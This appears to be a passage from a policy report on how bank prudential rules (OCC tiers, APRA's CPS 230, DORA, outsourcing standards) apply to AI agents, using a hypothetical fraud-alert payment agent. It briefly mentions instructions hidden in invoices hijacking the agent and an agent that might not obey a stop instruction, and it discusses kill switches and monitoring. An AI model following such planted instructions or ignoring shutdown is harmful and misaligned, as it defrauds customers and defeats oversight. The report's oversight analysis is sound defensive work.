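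Impact and reliance correspond closely to the OCC's consequences and transfer of agency, so the main difference is complexity. On the draft's dimensions, the OCC's rules-based payment agent would score high on impact and reliance but low on complexity, while the drafting tool would score low on the first two and high on complexity. If a bank averaged the three scores, the low complexity score would lower the payment agent's grade, and the bank might give it lighter controls than it needs. The bank could avoid this by using impact to set a minimum grade and complexity only to raise it. That would also address the earlier problem of the script and the alert agent, which have the same impact but different error rates.

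### Changing the alert agent's permissions

Suppose a bank uses the OCC's factors to sort its agents into four grades of its own, from low to very high. It considers four versions of the alert agent that have the same language model and instructions and differ only in their permissions.

| Permission | A serious failure | Can the bank undo it? | Grade | Impact and reliance in the MAS draft's terms |
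|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | An employee follows bad advice, or customer data leaks | Bad advice, if someone notices in time; a leak, no | Low | Low impact, low reliance |
| Hold only | Thousands of legitimate payments stop | Mostly | Medium | Medium impact, medium reliance |
| Release up to $10,000 | Many payments reach criminals | Seldom | High | High impact, high reliance |
| Release with no limit | One payment causes a loss that threatens the bank | Seldom | Very high | Very high impact, high reliance |

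Every row has the same complexity because all four versions use the same model. A bank that graded agents mainly by their technology would therefore give all four the same controls.

The read-only version searches the building firm's records and writes a recommendation, and an employee decides. Its grade is low, but it still sees customers' payment histories, and instructions hidden in an invoice could lead it to type private details into a search of an outside website.

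If the agent is allowed to hold payments, it can affect customers before anyone has approved its decision. An employee can reverse most mistakes by releasing the payment later, but by then a family may have lost the house they were buying because their deposit was late. The number of mistakes also matters. If a faulty update made the agent hold every payment, 20,000 payments would stop in a day.

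This grade also depends on what the payment system does with a flagged payment that nobody holds. If the payment waits for an employee, the agent can only cause delay, but if it goes through automatically after an hour, the agent can release it by doing nothing. A bank might let a hold-only agent review payments of every size because it assumes a hold does little damage. If unheld payments are released automatically, that agent would belong in the bottom row of the table.

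The power to release money affects reversibility most, even with a limit of $10,000 per payment, because thieves often move stolen money on within minutes and the bank may never get it back. The limit doesn't cap the total. The agent handles about 833 alerts an hour, so a fault that made it release every payment could let out as much as $8.3 million an hour. The actual loss would normally be far smaller, since most flagged payments are legitimate and many are well under the limit. But a gang that discovered the fault could send hundreds of payments of $9,900. An additional daily limit on releases to any one payee would force the gang to find many more accounts to receive the money.

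Removing the limit makes the worst possible mistake much larger. One wrongful release of a company's $50 million payment would cost as much as 5,000 wrongful releases at the old limit and could threaten a small bank's solvency.

Classifying systems by purpose would miss these differences, because every version reviews fraud alerts. The EU's AI Act classifies systems largely by purpose. It lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the alert agent would probably fall outside that entry whether it could only read records or could release millions. Likewise, state examiners' tiers will separate the four versions only if those tiers are based partly on permissions.

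Agents with the same grade can also pose different risks. The hold-only agent might be "medium" because it inconveniences many people, and they complain. An agent that summarizes customers' medical hardship claims might be "medium" because of the data it handles, and a leak could go unnoticed for months. If the bank applies the same standard medium-grade controls to both, such as a monthly review of complaints, it will catch problems with only the first. In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu calls this mistake "under-classification", or painting with too broad a brush. A bank can reduce the problem by recording why each agent received its grade and choosing controls to match.

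### Small permissions that add up

An agent's permissions can each look safe alone but be dangerous in combination. Suppose the payments team lets the alert agent add suppliers to a list of trusted payees, so that the monitoring software stops flagging routine payments to them. This permission would get a low risk grade on its own, because adding a name moves no money and an employee can remove it at any time. But suppose a fraudster then gets a $6,000 invoice past the agent, which releases the payment and adds the supplier to the list. The next payment, for $200,000, raises no alert, so no employee sees it and the $10,000 limit never applies.

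A more practical approach is for the bank to list the few outcomes it most fears, such as money leaving, customer data leaving or a control being switched off, and identify which tools could together produce each one. Grading every combination of tools isn't feasible, because an agent with 12 tools has 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more. The OCC's factors are compatible with starting from outcomes, since they include the scope of an agent's permissions as a whole. Morrison Foerster note that a bank may treat the breadth of those permissions as part of its "attack surface", the set of points where an attacker could get in.

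Permissions can also grow slowly. If a bank regrades an agent only after a material change, it has to decide what counts as material. Suppose it treats any increase in the payment limit of up to 10% as minor, and the payments team raises the limit by 10% every month. After two years the limit is

$10,000 × 1.1²⁴ ≈ $98,500,

and no single increase has triggered a new assessment. The remedy is cheap: compare each proposed change with the version the bank last graded, not with last month's version.

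### Agents that rely on one another

Banks will increasingly have several agents working on the same customer, and grading each one separately can understate their combined risk. Suppose an onboarding agent checks new business customers and writes "identity verified" in their files. The alert agent reads that note when it decides whether to release a payment. If each agent independently missed 5% of sham companies, 1 in 400 would get past both. But if the alert agent relies on the note, almost every sham company that gets past the first agent also gets past the second, so close to 1 in 20 get past both. Two agents built on the same language model may also miss the same sham companies even if neither reads the other's notes.

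An agent can also act through other agents. A read-only agent that can send requests to the alert agent may be able to get a payment released, for example by passing on a false statement that an employee has confirmed the invoice. Its grade should then reflect what it can cause other agents to do. In practice, the bank would map which agents can instruct or inform which others and follow the links until they reach a payment or a customer's record. Interdependencies are one of the OCC's nine factors, so an examiner has a reason to ask for such a map.

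It is less clear whether a bank should also add up the risk from all its agents. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to aggregate AI risk or set a separate appetite for it. A sensible argument for this is that a wrongful payment costs the same whether an agent or an employee released it. The bank already counts such losses as operational risk, so a separate total for AI could count them twice.

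The argument is weaker when many agents share a cause of failure. If a vendor's update makes the underlying model worse at reading documents, the bank may approve bad loans, release fraudulent payments and miss suspicious customers in the same week. The reports on credit, operational and compliance risk would each show a modest rise, and anyone reading only one of them would miss the connection. To deal with this, a bank needs a list of which agents depend on which model, but not a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary is consistent with this, since it includes concentrations among the matters that internal reports may cover.

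### Who checks the grade

In all of these schemes, the bank makes the first assessment and has reasons to be lenient. A high grade means more testing, more monitoring and a later launch. The payments team stands to save the work of more than 400 people and knows the agent better than anyone else in the bank, so its view will influence the grade. A low grade can also mean less scrutiny from OCC examiners, who have been told to tailor their work to how material each use is. The agents that most need a second look may be those the bank has wrongly graded as minor.

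The second line of defence is supposed to catch this by assigning its own grade before it sees the payments team's. Examiners come next, but a joint rule recently adopted by the OCC and the FDIC may limit what they can do. The rule sets a higher standard for formal criticism and, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing their risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation.

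If an examiner finds an unjustifiably low grade before any money is lost, it looks much like a documentation problem. For the version of the alert agent with no payment limit, the examiner could argue that the possible loss is a material financial risk. That argument would be harder to make for the hold-only version, whose failures mostly hurt customers rather than the bank's finances. Examiners can still raise the matter informally, and many banks would listen. Even so, in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners' criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

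Examiners have an advantage over any single bank because they see how many banks grade their agents. If nine banks give a high grade to an agent that can release payments and a tenth gives a similar agent a low one, the tenth should have to explain why. This comparison works only if "high" means roughly the same thing at each bank, and the OCC has not asked banks to adopt its tiers or anyone else's. An examiner can instead compare the agents' permissions directly: which tools each agent has, how much money it can release in a day, and what happens to a payment if the agent does nothing.

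## Operational risk: agents inside a bank's critical operations

Good controls make an agent's failures rarer and smaller, but some agents will still fail. Operational risk rules start from that assumption and require a bank to manage the everyday ways its business can go wrong and to keep its most important services running when something does. Australia's standard, CPS 230, is easier to apply to agents than model risk rules are, because a bank does not first have to decide what kind of technology an agent is. But the standard measures disruption mostly by how long a service is down, and a faulty agent can keep a service running while performing it incorrectly.

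### What CPS 230 requires

APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) sets out the standard's enforceable text alongside advice on meeting it. Operational risks are those that may result from "inadequate or failed internal processes or systems", from what people do or fail to do, or from outside events. If the alert agent releases a payment to a fraudster, a system has failed, so the definition covers the mistake just as it would if a clerk had made it. When planning, a bank must also assess how new technologies affect its operational risk, so it should consider the agent before launch.

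A critical operation is a process that would materially harm customers or the bank's role in the financial system if it were disrupted beyond the level the bank has decided it can tolerate. The standard's minimum list for banks includes payments, deposit-taking, custody, settlements, clearing and customer enquiries, and a bank that leaves one out must be able to justify it. A chatbot that explains why a card has stopped working therefore supports a critical operation, even though it moves no money. For each critical operation, the bank must document the people, technology and suppliers involved and how they depend on one another. This includes the alert agent, because every flagged payment passes through it.

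The board then approves tolerance levels for each critical operation. CPS 230 requires three: the longest disruption the bank would accept, the most data it would accept losing, and the minimum service it would maintain while using backup arrangements. For example, a bank might decide that a fault can delay a payment by at most four hours, that it can lose at most five minutes of records, and that its backup must handle at least 60% of normal volume. APRA can make a bank change its tolerances, and can set them itself where it sees heightened risk or a material weakness.

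A business continuity plan describes how the bank would stay within those levels. It must include triggers for recognising a disruption, the actions that follow and the resources those actions need. The bank must run a continuity exercise every year and test the plan against severe but plausible scenarios. A useful exercise for the alert agent would be to switch it off on a busy afternoon and measure how long the queue gets.

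If a disruption pushes a critical operation outside its tolerance, the bank must notify APRA within 24 hours. It must also notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that it determines is likely to have a material effect on its finances or on its ability to maintain critical operations. If an event meets both tests, the 24-hour deadline applies. The bank need not notify APRA of smaller incidents and near misses under these tests, but it must record them, deal with them and take them into account when it judges whether its controls work. Where APRA finds material weaknesses, it can require an independent review, require the bank to hold more capital or put conditions on its licence. The latest changes to the standard, in APRA's *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management*, concern contracts with bodies such as central banks and do not affect these requirements.

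British and European rules follow a similar pattern, and the consultancy Grant Thornton describes CPS 230 as consistent with both. In the UK, a bank identifies its "important business services" and sets an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable. The tolerance must include a time limit, and the bank can add other measures. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA has encouraged firms to ask whether they can see all the assets, dependencies and suppliers behind these services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers technology specifically. It comes closer to covering an agent that keeps running but makes mistakes, because it counts damage to both the integrity and the availability of data, and its definition of a critical function mentions defective performance.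 Its reporting rules also use numerical thresholds, such as the number of clients affected, while APRA leaves more to the bank's judgment.

### What APRA found in late 2025

In its industry letter of 30 April 2026, APRA explains what these duties mean for AI. The letter resulted from the late-2025 examination of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and several of its findings directly concern agents.

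APRA found that identity and access controls, which govern who can enter which systems, had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". Banks usually design these controls for employees, who have a job title, a manager who reviews their access, and a last day at work, when the bank closes their account. An agent has none of these, and the bank may run dozens of copies of it at once. If the copies share one account, the log will show that the account released a payment but not which copy did it. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre published interim guidance on agents in August 2026. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the guidance recommends one identity per agent. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it also recommends tight limits on access.

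APRA also found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted programming were straining change control, the process by which a bank approves and tests alterations to its systems. Agents add another problem, because a bank can change an agent's behavior without touching any code. Suppose someone on the payments team adds a line to the alert agent's instructions: "Treat suppliers registered for more than two weeks as established." The building firm's supplier registered three weeks ago, so the payment might now go straight through. Because the line is in plain English and looks like a note to staff, it may go live without a test unless the bank treats instructions as software.

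Firms relied on point-in-time tests and samples to check their AI. APRA considers both ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time", and found that few firms had continuous monitoring. APRA's criticism is mostly right, though the alert agent would not learn from its alerts unless the bank built it to. Its results can still get worse when the vendor updates the model or fraudsters change their methods. How often the bank samples matters more than the fact that it samples. Checking a few hundred alerts every quarter could leave a fault undetected for three months, while checking the same number every day might catch it the same day.

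Other problems described in the letter make these harder to fix. Besides the shortage of specialist skills in audit and risk teams, APRA found that many boards were still developing the knowledge of AI they need to challenge management, and relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. APRA also expects "credible fallback processes" wherever AI supports a critical operation. For the alert agent, the bank would need another way to review 20,000 payments a day.

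Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Clayton Utz, argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the regulator's letter changes more than its tone suggests, with expectations that go "materially beyond" the wording of CPS 230 and its companion standards. Some do. CPS 230 requires a bank to test its controls regularly, at a frequency that depends on the risk, whereas in the letter APRA asks for continuous monitoring. But the expectation of a fallback adds little to the existing duty to have a credible continuity plan, and the inventory of AI uses resembles the documentation a bank must already keep of the technology behind each critical operation. A bank that already met CPS 230 thoroughly would have less to do than the law firm implies.

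APRA looked only at large firms and didn't say how many had each weakness, so its letter is a poor guide to how common the problems are. APRA seems to think the problems persist. In August it was planning reviews of AI governance and of CPS 230, according to *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026). In November its chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). APRA's 2027 stress test will model AI-driven disruption for the first time (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*).

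### An agent that keeps working and is wrong

APRA's guide describes the longest acceptable disruption as the time a service can be "unavailable". This description suits a power cut or a crashed database. It would also suit an alert agent that held every payment, since customers would complain within the hour and the bank could measure how long they had waited.

Now suppose that at 9 a.m. a vendor's update makes the agent worse at spotting altered invoices. It wrongly releases 2% of the payments it reviews, and staff find out at 3 p.m. At 20,000 alerts a day, the agent handles

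20,000 × 6 ÷ 24 = 5,000 alerts in those six hours.

Two percent of these is 100 payments. Since the agent can release up to $10,000 at a time, as much as $1 million has gone to the wrong people. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably have made at most one such mistake.

The bank stayed within all its tolerances. No payment was delayed, so there was no downtime, and the bank lost no data. The minimum service level did not apply, because under CPS 230 it applies only while a bank is using backup arrangements, and this bank had not switched to them because it did not know it needed to.

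The totals might not reveal the fault. Suppose the agent normally holds 10% of the payments it reviews, or 500 in six hours, and the update reduces that to 400. Chance alone would seldom move the number by more than about 40, so a drop of 100 would be suspicious if nothing else had changed. But the mix of payments changes all the time, because wages are paid at the end of the month and fraud rises before holidays. If the share of payments held normally varies between 7% and 12%, a fall to 8% would not indicate a fault.

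A bank can fill this gap itself by setting a tolerance for errors as well as for downtime. It can do so under CPS 230, which already requires banks to define their appetite for operational risk and support it with indicators and limits. In the April letter, APRA also told boards to have clear triggers for acting when AI is "not operating as expected", a phrase broad enough to include an agent that is running but making errors. If banks did not set such limits, APRA could use its existing power to set tolerance levels for them, at least where it found heightened risk.

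An error limit works only if someone is measuring errors. Four employees who spend ten minutes on each alert can recheck 144 random alerts in six hours. If the agent is wrongly releasing 2% of payments, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.95.

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a check finds a wrongful release is about 1.4%. The bank could therefore cut the agent's payment limit as soon as it confirms a single wrongful release, and with one check a day it would have a false alarm about every 70 days. This assumes that the employees recognise fraud when they see it. It also works only for large faults, because the employees could still take weeks to notice a rise in the error rate to 1 in 1,000.

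### When the bank has to tell APRA

The 24-hour reporting deadline does not apply to the six-hour fault, because payments stayed within tolerance. Under the 72-hour test, the bank has to decide whether the financial impact is likely to be material. A $1 million impact is less than an hour's profit for a bank that earns $10 billion a year, but a fifth of the annual profit of one that earns $5 million. The same fault, with the same number of victims, would therefore probably be notifiable only at the smaller bank.

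The bank may also struggle to work out how much it has lost. At 3 p.m. it knows that some of the morning's 4,600 releases were wrong but not which ones. Rechecking them all at ten minutes each would take 767 hours, or 32 employees working for three eight-hour days, which would use up the whole 72 hours. Checking a random sample of 500 would take about 83 hours of work and be enough for an estimate. It would turn up around 11 bad payments, from which the bank could infer a total of about 100. A bank that has to report within three days should decide in advance how it will make such an estimate.

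In this example, how long the fault goes unnoticed matters most. Each day, the agent would wrongly release 400 payments worth up to $4 million. After 90 days, the total would be 36,000 payments worth up to $360 million, which even a very large bank would have to treat as material. The 72-hour notification period starts only when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so a bank with poor monitoring could meet the deadline even if it told APRA three months after the fault began. It would then have to explain why its controls had missed the fault.

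The incident could become notifiable sooner if the bank switches the agent off and can't review the alerts any other way. Its ability to maintain payments would then be in doubt, which alone can meet the 72-hour test. A large bank with a good fallback could probably treat the six-hour fault as an internal incident, but it would be wise to call APRA anyway. The April letter strongly encourages firms to raise unexpected AI risks early, and APRA would rather hear about a faulty update while other banks may be running it. If a fraudster caused the errors by hiding instructions in invoices, the bank may also have had an information security incident, which falls under another standard, CPS 234. APRA does not require a separate notification for each standard.

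### Switching the agent off

At 3 p.m. the obvious response is to stop the agent, but the bank then needs its fallback. Suppose it once employed 400 people to review alerts and has kept 40. Together they clear 240 alerts an hour, while more than 830 arrive. Even if all 40 stayed until midnight, about 2,000 payments would have been waiting for more than four hours by then. That exceeds the bank's tolerance, so it has to notify APRA.

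While the faulty agent runs, it sends about 17 payments an hour to the wrong people without breaching any tolerance. Switching it off protects customers' money but causes a breach that the bank must report. Managers who are judged on their tolerances therefore have an incentive to wait for more evidence before acting. A tolerance for errors would weaken that incentive, because leaving the agent on would then count as a breach too.

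The bank has other fallbacks besides staff. It can go back to the previous version of the agent if the vendor still offers it. It can use a fixed script that holds payments above $5,000 to new payees and releases everything else, which is quick but would let through most small frauds. Or it can keep the agent running but stop it from releasing payments, so that it sorts the alerts and the 40 employees start with the ones most likely to be genuine. This last option seems best for the first few hours, since an agent that misjudges invoices may still sort alerts well enough.

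Switching off an agent can also make things worse if nobody has checked how other systems will respond. If the payment system releases unheld payments automatically, switching off the alert agent would let through every payment it had not yet reviewed. Guidance from an operational resilience group, which Financial Institutions News (2026) summarised in June, recommends designing agents to "fail safely". For this agent, that means setting the payment system to hold unreviewed payments before switching the agent off. A safe default for one agent may be harmful for another. If an agent answers calls from customers who have lost their cards, for example, blocking the card is usually safer than doing nothing.

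The switch should also work even if the agent does not follow an instruction to stop. The language model processes that instruction as text, and a model that is misreading invoices might misread it too. It is safer for the payment system to reject the agent's login. Heaton reports similar advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which tells organisations not to rely on safety features built into the model. The identity problem becomes urgent here because if the agent shares an account with the software that pays salaries, the bank cannot lock out one without the other.

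Someone also has to decide to use the switch. In June and July 2026, APRA and ASIC, Australia's markets and consumer regulator, held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Most of the discussion was about faster cyberattacks, but the regulators also mentioned "unintended actions" by agents. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) lists questions that participants thought boards should ask, including whether the bank has made its shutdown decisions in advance and tested them under pressure. If a key decision would be debated for the first time during an incident, the bank should treat that as a priority gap. The list records participants' opinions, not evidence of what works. Deciding in advance still makes sense for the alert agent, because a two-hour meeting about whether to stop it could allow up to 33 more wrongful releases. The bank could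 let the duty manager stop the agent after one confirmed wrongful release, and require senior approval only to restart it.

### Unfinished work and reversals

Stopping an agent leaves work half done. If each alert stays open for 30 minutes on average, because some customers take hours to send an invoice, around 420 are open at any moment. The state of each one depends on the agent's last action.

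| The agent's last action | What it leaves behind | Can the bank reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Held the building firm's payment | A payment that nobody is looking at | Yes, though the firm may have missed a deadline |
| Asked the firm for an invoice | A reply that nobody reads | No, but an employee can take over the conversation |
| Released the payment without recording it | A file that still shows a hold, so an employee may pay the supplier again | Only if the receiving bank still has the money and returns it |
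| Added the supplier to the trusted list | Later payments that raise no alert | Yes, but someone must also review every payment made since |

If the bank has time, it can stop giving the agent new alerts and let it finish the open ones. That avoids most of these problems and suits a planned update. It is the wrong choice when the agent is releasing money to criminals, because the agent could release more while finishing the open alerts.

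A bank that stops an agent in an emergency needs records that survive the stop. One method, long used in databases, is to log each action before carrying it out and again once it is complete. Somebody then has to check any action that has a first entry but no second. If each payment also has a unique number and the payment system blocks any number it has already released, an employee working from an out-of-date file can't repeat a payment that has already been made. Staff should check the agent's log against the payment system's records, because a faulty agent may have recorded things that did not happen.

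The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates firms in Dubai's international financial centre, calls the aim "trusted recovery". The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) explains that this means restoring critical operations with confidence in the identities, systems, data and transaction records behind them, as well as getting the service back. The paper, written with a Cambridge research initiative, is for discussion and has no regulatory force, but its idea improves on a tolerance measured in hours. Suppose the bank restarts a repaired alert agent at 5 p.m. The service is back, but the trusted list may still contain suppliers that the faulty version added, and payments to them will never reach the repaired agent. Other agents may also have relied on what the faulty version wrote. If a lending agent approved a loan after reading "invoice verified" in the building firm's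 file, the loan will remain in place even after the bank undoes the release.

DFSA also distinguishes between controlling what an agent is permitted to do and controlling whether it produces the outcomes the bank intends. All 100 wrongful releases were permitted actions, below the limit and made through the proper tool, so a log of forbidden actions would be empty.

### Lessons from algorithmic trading

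Securities regulators have dealt with software that acts by itself for much longer than banks have had AI agents. Their best-known case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $460 million through a fault in the program that sent its orders to market. The SEC (2013), the American securities regulator, traced the fault to a disused function that Knight had left in the program. A code change in 2005 had broken the function, so it could not detect when an order had been filled. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, missing one server, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. On August 1, some customers' orders triggered the old function, which kept sending orders to market even after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

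Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. The orders continued while technicians looked for the cause. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, more than the alert agent could release in an hour if it let every payment through.

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, the market access rule, in 2010, and Knight was the first enforcement case under it. The rule requires firms that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that stop erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. The SEC also found weak testing of new code and too little written guidance for staff on handling a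 major incident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and introduce it under preset limits. It must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders. It also needs a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on.

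Much of this would work for agents. The Knight case shows why reaching a limit on the alert agent's total releases should automatically cut the agent off. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed Knight's fault within seconds. The equivalent for the agent is to check that each release matches one alert and one customer's instruction. The 97 emails are a reason for using triggers that at least pause the agent automatically, rather than send a message that someone has to read. The SEC's criticism of Knight's reviews also applies to anyone auditing an agent. Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, but it should also have asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

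Preset limits are much less useful against the six-hour fault. Almost any cap on volume would have stopped Knight's program, because it sent thousands of times too many orders. The alert agent normally releases 4,500 payments in six hours. If they average $2,000, they total $9 million. The fault adds 100 more payments, and even if each were for the full $10,000, the total would be only $10 million. That is below any cap with enough room for a busy day, say $12 million. An agent that has become slightly worse can therefore stay within its limits for months.

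Trading rules also depend on features of markets that payments lack. Orders have a few standard fields, so a simple program can reject one with an absurd price or quantity, but it cannot tell whether an invoice is genuine, which is why the bank wanted an agent. A trading firm can calculate its gains and losses from moment to moment, while a bank may not learn that a payment was wrongly released until a customer complains. A trading firm can also sell shares it bought by mistake, usually at a loss, whereas a bank has to ask for a stolen payment to be returned.

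The kill function has the same limitation, since it cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. A bank could build a similar control by holding each payment the agent releases in a queue for 30 minutes before sending it, so that stopping the agent would also stop the queue. Customers who expect instant payments would dislike the delay, and in the six-hour example it would have stopped only about eight of the 100 payments, because the other 92 would have left before anyone knew of the problem.

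## Outsourcing: the companies behind a bank's agents

Few banks build everything an agent needs, so most depend on outside companies that they do not control and often cannot inspect. The company that supplies the language model, for example, can switch off a bank's agent. Outsourcing rules hold the bank responsible for what its suppliers do and prescribe much of what their contracts contain. These rules suit a vendor that sells the bank a finished agent, but they are harder to apply to the developer of the underlying model, with which the bank may have no contract.

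### Outsourcing, material service providers and fourth parties

Outsourcing traditionally means having another company perform a continuing activity that the bank does or could do itself. APRA defined it roughly this way in CPS 231, the standard CPS 230 replaced. A bank that pays an outside firm to review its payment alerts has clearly outsourced the work. It is less clear whether a bank has outsourced anything if it builds the alert agent itself and rents only the language model. The bank still reviews its own alerts, and it could not realistically have built the model.

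APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) mostly avoids this question by defining a material service provider as one that the bank relies on to undertake a critical operation, or one that exposes the bank to material operational risk. Payments are a critical operation, so a company that supplies the alert agent is almost certainly material. The agent itself is not a service provider, because it cannot sign a contract or accept liability.

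A fourth party is a company that a service provider relies on to deliver its service to the bank. A model's developer is a fourth party if the bank buys a finished agent from a software vendor that rents the model, but a service provider if the bank rents the model directly. The bank depends on the model equally in both cases, but its duties towards the developer are very different.

The word "outsourcing" still appears in one part of CPS 230, which requires internal audit to review any proposed material arrangement that involves outsourcing a critical operation. A respondent asked for clearer definitions of this and several overlapping terms, but APRA made no change. A bank that rents only a model therefore can't be sure that the review is compulsory. Doing one anyway would be sensible, since a review costs much less than rebuilding an agent around a different supplier.

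### What CPS 230 requires of a supplier contract

The bank must carry out due diligence before it enters a material arrangement or materially changes one. It has to assess whether the provider can keep delivering the service, and consider the risks of the provider's location and of relying too heavily on one company. The assessment also covers the companies the provider relies on.

The contract must set service levels, cover audit access and control of data, and let the bank end all or part of the arrangement. The provider must disclose other material providers it relies on and accept liability for its subcontractors' failures. APRA must be able to obtain documents and visit the provider. The bank also needs to be able to leave the arrangement in an orderly way, which for the alert agent would mean getting back its instructions, logs and saved test cases in a form another vendor's software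 can use.

The bank must notify APRA within 20 business days of signing an agreement on which a critical operation relies, and before entering any material offshoring arrangement. An arrangement counts as offshoring if the work is done outside Australia, wherever the supplier is incorporated. Running an American developer's model in a Sydney data centre is therefore not offshoring, but it could become offshoring if the cloud host sends requests to Singapore whenever the Sydney data centre is busy.

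These duties work best for a service that stays the same until someone renegotiates the contract. A developer can change a model's behavior overnight without changing the contract. The bank has to repeat its due diligence when it materially modifies the arrangement, and notify APRA again when the agreement materially changes. An update that doubled the alert agent's error rate might trigger neither duty. The bank can avoid this by naming the model version in the contract, so that a new version requires an amendment.

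A developer may offer a small bank only its standard terms, with no right to audit or visit, and the bank may lack the bargaining power to change them. CPS 230 relaxes its contract requirements for listed types of supplier that use standard terms, such as central banks, exchanges and payment schemes, but AI developers are not on the list. The bank could ask APRA for a specific exemption, or buy the model through a larger company that accepts the required terms. Otherwise, it cannot use the model for a critical operation without breaching the standard.

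### Tracing the alert agent's supply chain

Suppose the bank buys the alert agent's software from a vendor. The vendor rents a model from a developer and runs the agent on a cloud host's servers. The software reaches the payment system and the company register through connectors, which are small programs that link the model to its tools.

| Link | Its status for the bank | What the bank can examine | What it probably cannot |
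|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Material service provider | Instructions, logs, test results and records of changes | Anything the vendor does not know about the model |
| Model developer | Fourth party, unless the bank also has a direct contract | The model's answers to the bank's own tests, and published documents | Training data and the details of each update |
| Cloud host | Fourth party, though often a direct provider under another contract | Security reports, server locations and past outages | Which other banks would lose service at the same time |
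| Connectors | Part of the vendor's service, another company's product, or free software with no provider | Permissions, and the code if it is public | Whether a volunteer who maintains free code will keep doing so |

The bank's audit rights are strongest against the vendor, which may know little about how the model works. CPS 230 requires the bank to have an approach to managing the risks from fourth parties that support a critical operation, and APRA suggests taking reasonable steps to list those parties. But the standard does not require the bank to have a contract with the model's developer. The bank can best protect itself by requiring the vendor to get what the bank needs from the developer, such as advance notice of updates, and pass it on.

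The right to audit the developer would help the bank less than the right to audit most other suppliers. An auditor who visits a call centre can listen to calls and check whether staff follow the script, but one who visits the developer would learn little about why the model held the building firm's payment. The bank would gain more from a fixed model version, prompt incident reports, and permission to run its own tests.

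The vendor is responsible for any free connector it supplies as part of its product, but if the bank's own programmers download one, no supplier has promised to fix it, and the bank should treat it like code it wrote itself. ASIC, which runs Australia's company register, is in one of CPS 230's exempt categories because it is a regulator. The bank would therefore not need the right to audit ASIC before letting the agent check how long ago a supplier registered, even if the bank relied heavily on the answer.

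Under APRA's guide, a bank that uses a service provider still owns the risk. If a faulty connector returns the wrong company's record and the agent releases a payment because of it, the bank has to answer to APRA, even if it later recovers money from the vendor.

### What APRA found

In its late-2025 review, APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for many uses of AI. Few had shown robust contingency plans, or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. APRA saw limited evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how suppliers handled data. Developers' models were also increasingly embedded in other software, so a firm might not know which model it was using or what data it had been trained on.

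The timing of the review explains part of this. Firms had until a contract's next renewal or July 1, 2026, whichever came first, to bring older agreements into line with CPS 230, according to an APRA paper quoted by ASFA (2024), the Australian pension funds' association. So in late 2025 some firms were still allowed to have contracts that fell short. But the deadline will not have solved the problem of model updates, because CPS 230 does not mention them. APRA now expects firms to map the whole AI supply chain, understand material changes in a model's behavior, and check that their plans for replacing critical AI providers are feasible.

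### Supervising the suppliers directly

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC are less prescriptive. Their joint guidance of June 2023 covers supplier relationships from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination, and calls for closer oversight of suppliers that support critical activities. It recommends many of the contract terms that CPS 230 makes compulsory, including audit rights and limits on subcontracting. Because the guidance has no exception for AI, it covers the company that sells the alert agent, even though the agencies' model risk guidance excludes the agent itself.

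The Bank Service Company Act also lets American agencies examine some services that outside companies perform for banks. The EU and the UK have gone further by choosing individual suppliers for continuing oversight.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets three European authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. Any outside company that provides software or data services to a bank can count as a technology supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* An AI developer is therefore eligible. The authorities consider how much damage the supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. They find candidates by starting with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The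 European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

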